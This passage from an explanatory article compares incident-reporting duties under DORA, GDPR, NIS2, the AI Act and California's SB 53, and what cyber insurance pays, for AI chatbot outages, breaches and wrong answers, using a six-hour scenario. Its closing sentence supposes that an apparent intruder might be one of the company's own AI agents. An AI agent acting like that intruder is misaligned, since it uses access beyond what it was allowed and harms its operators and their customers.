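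A chatbot might not count as a cloud service, though software sold over the internet often does. If ChatGPT counts, OpenAI's outage of 4 February 2026 may have fallen seven minutes short of the one-hour limit. Five of the eleven OpenAI outages described earlier lasted more than two hours, so they would have met DORA's downtime threshold at a bank that depended on ChatGPT for an important function.

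DORA also requires banks to plan how they would leave a supplier and to consider whether they rely too heavily on one. EU regulators can directly supervise suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank's supplier is therefore under direct supervision if the bank buys a model through one of those clouds, but may not be if it buys from the model's developer.

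The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies regardless of cause. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. An organisation has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Temporary loss of access can count as a breach, for example if a hospital cannot open its patients' records.

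### What insurers pay for

Insurers care about the cause of an incident because it helps them estimate the chance of a claim. A typical cyber policy has one section for a *security failure*, such as an intrusion or a flood of malicious requests, and another for a *system failure*, meaning an unplanned outage with no attacker. Some policies exclude system failures or set a lower limit for them. Cover for an outage at a supplier is often an optional extra, and many policies exclude failures of power or telecommunications networks.

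On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Because no attacker was involved, customers without system-failure cover could claim little. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would pay only 10–20% of it.

Policies also have a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, before they pay for lost income. Suppose a company loses $20,000 for every hour its chatbot is down and its policy has an eight-hour waiting period. A six-hour outage costs the company $120,000, and the insurer pays nothing. After a ten-hour outage, some policies would cover only the last two hours, or $40,000, while others would cover all ten, or $200,000. Only one of OpenAI's eleven outages lasted more than eight hours, and only for some services, so insurance is a poor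 substitute for a backup provider.

Insurance cover can also depend on who the attacker was. Since 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers and customers may argue over who was behind an attack, which investigators often cannot establish.

If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the company would normally claim on its liability insurance, because cyber policies were not written for model errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The sum was only about C$800, but one mistake in a widely used model could produce thousands of similar claims at once. Insurers fear such losses because their business relies on claims being mostly independent.

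Some insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of liability policy, which would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. With such wording, a company could be insured for harm caused by the intruder who changed the hospital's guideline but not for harm caused by the model's arithmetic errors.

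Other insurers sell cover for these errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began to offer similar policies through Lloyd's. The customer and insurer agree on a level of accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls well below it and causes a loss. To show that accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%, a customer would need to grade only about 140 answers from before the drop and 140 from after. Showing a subtle fault takes thousands of graded answers, as in the earlier example of a staged release, so these policies suit large declines much better.

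In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) tries to put attacks and model errors on one scale by linking each to financial losses. The taxonomy has nine groups of threats, including poisoning, bias and unreliable outputs. Each leads to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to legal or reputational costs. A company could then compare the expected cost of a theft with that of a wrong answer and decide how much money to keep in reserve.

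Huwyler sorted all 133 incidents from a public database into the taxonomy's nine groups, classifying 61% as misuse and 27% as unreliable outputs. These are shares of reported incidents, and an insurer could not use them as rates because nobody knows how many AI systems ran without an incident. The taxonomy covers attacks that overload a model and attacks through suppliers, but it has no obvious group for an outage without an attacker, such as one caused by a maintenance error.

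### Six hours offline

Suppose a company in Ireland runs a chatbot on its own large model. At 09:00 on a Monday, its staff discover that an intruder with a stolen password has copied users' chats. They take the service down to shut the intruder out, and restore it at 15:00. One customer, a German bank, uses the chatbot to handle payment problems, a task the bank has classified as an important function.

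The table compares this breach with two other six-hour events. In one, an engineer's bad setting takes the service down. In the other, a bad setting leaves the service running but makes some of its answers wrong.

| Rule and category | First report | Breach and outage | Outage from a bad setting | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, personal data breach | Company and bank to data protection authorities, 72 hours | Yes | Rarely | Only if they expose personal data |
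| NIS2, significant incident | Company to the national cybersecurity authority, 24 hours | Yes, if it is a cloud service | Yes, if it is a cloud service | Probably not |
| DORA, major incident | Bank to its financial supervisor, 4 hours after classification | Yes, if a second threshold is met | Yes, if a second threshold is met | Perhaps, if they corrupt the bank's data |
| AI Act Article 55, serious incident | Company to the AI Office, 5 days under the code | Probably | No | Only after serious harm |
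| SB 53, critical safety incident | Company to California's emergency office, 15 days | No | No | No |
| Cyber insurance | Policyholder to insurer, as the policy requires | Pays for the breach response, often not for lost income | Often pays nothing | Usually pays nothing |

The table omits Article 73 because it has no practical effect yet and would require a report only after serious harm. California also has an older data breach law, which would apply if the intruder took certain information about the state's residents, such as passwords or identity numbers.

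The bank has the earliest deadline. If it classifies the incident as major at 13:00, it must notify its supervisor by 17:00 the same day, when the Irish company may still be working out what the intruder took. The company's early warning under NIS2 is due by 09:00 on Tuesday. The company must indicate whether it suspects malice, but does not need to explain the cause. Its fuller NIS2 report and GDPR notice are due by 09:00 on Thursday, and the bank's second report to its supervisor is due by 17:00 that day. A report to the AI Office would be due by Saturday.

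The company must also tell the bank about the stolen chats "without undue delay", because the bank is responsible for its customers' data. The bank's 72-hour deadline under the GDPR starts only when it learns of the breach, and a chain of suppliers can delay that by weeks. Fireworks began to discover a breach on 6 October, but Notion didn't learn of it until early November.

### Ten reports, and one event without an owner

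If every threshold is met, the breach requires at least ten documents. NIS2 and DORA each require three, the AI Office would receive two, and the company and the bank would each send one under the GDPR. The documents go to four kinds of authority, and much of their content is the same. The engineers needed to remove the intruder are often the people who can write them.

Some of this repetition is useful. The data protection authority needs to know whose chats were taken, so that those people can protect themselves. The financial supervisor needs to know whether payments are delayed and whether other banks use the same chatbot. The cybersecurity authority can warn other companies about the intruder's methods. A single report would either leave out something important or require every company to provide information irrelevant to most incidents.

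Separate categories also make the first response faster. The bank knows which supervisor to call and what to measure, and an early warning based on a suspicion does little harm if it is wrong. If the only category were defined by harm, the bank would have to wait until somebody was hurt. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has this weakness.

Repeated paperwork is the easier problem to fix. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point that would take one incident report from a company and pass it to the authorities that need it. This would remove much of the duplication, although different deadlines and definitions could still cause disputes.

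A shared form would not help with the last column of the table, where a system gives wrong answers for six hours. Wrong answers may do more damage than an outage of the same length, because people act on them. Yet the company would probably not have to tell anyone unless the answers exposed personal data or caused serious harm. Anthropic's three bugs lasted for weeks in 2025, and users learned the details because the company chose to publish them.

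Lawmakers could add a threshold for answer quality, but they would struggle to set it because a small rise in bad answers is much harder to notice than an outage, which anyone can time. A company that never looked for such a rise would have nothing to report. A more workable rule might require a report once a company has confirmed a fault that affected a set number of answers, though this would still penalise companies with good monitoring.

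Until the rules improve, the Irish company can save time by keeping one record of the incident, noting when its staff learned each fact. It can write all ten reports from that record and change the category later if the apparent intruder turns out to be one of its own agents.
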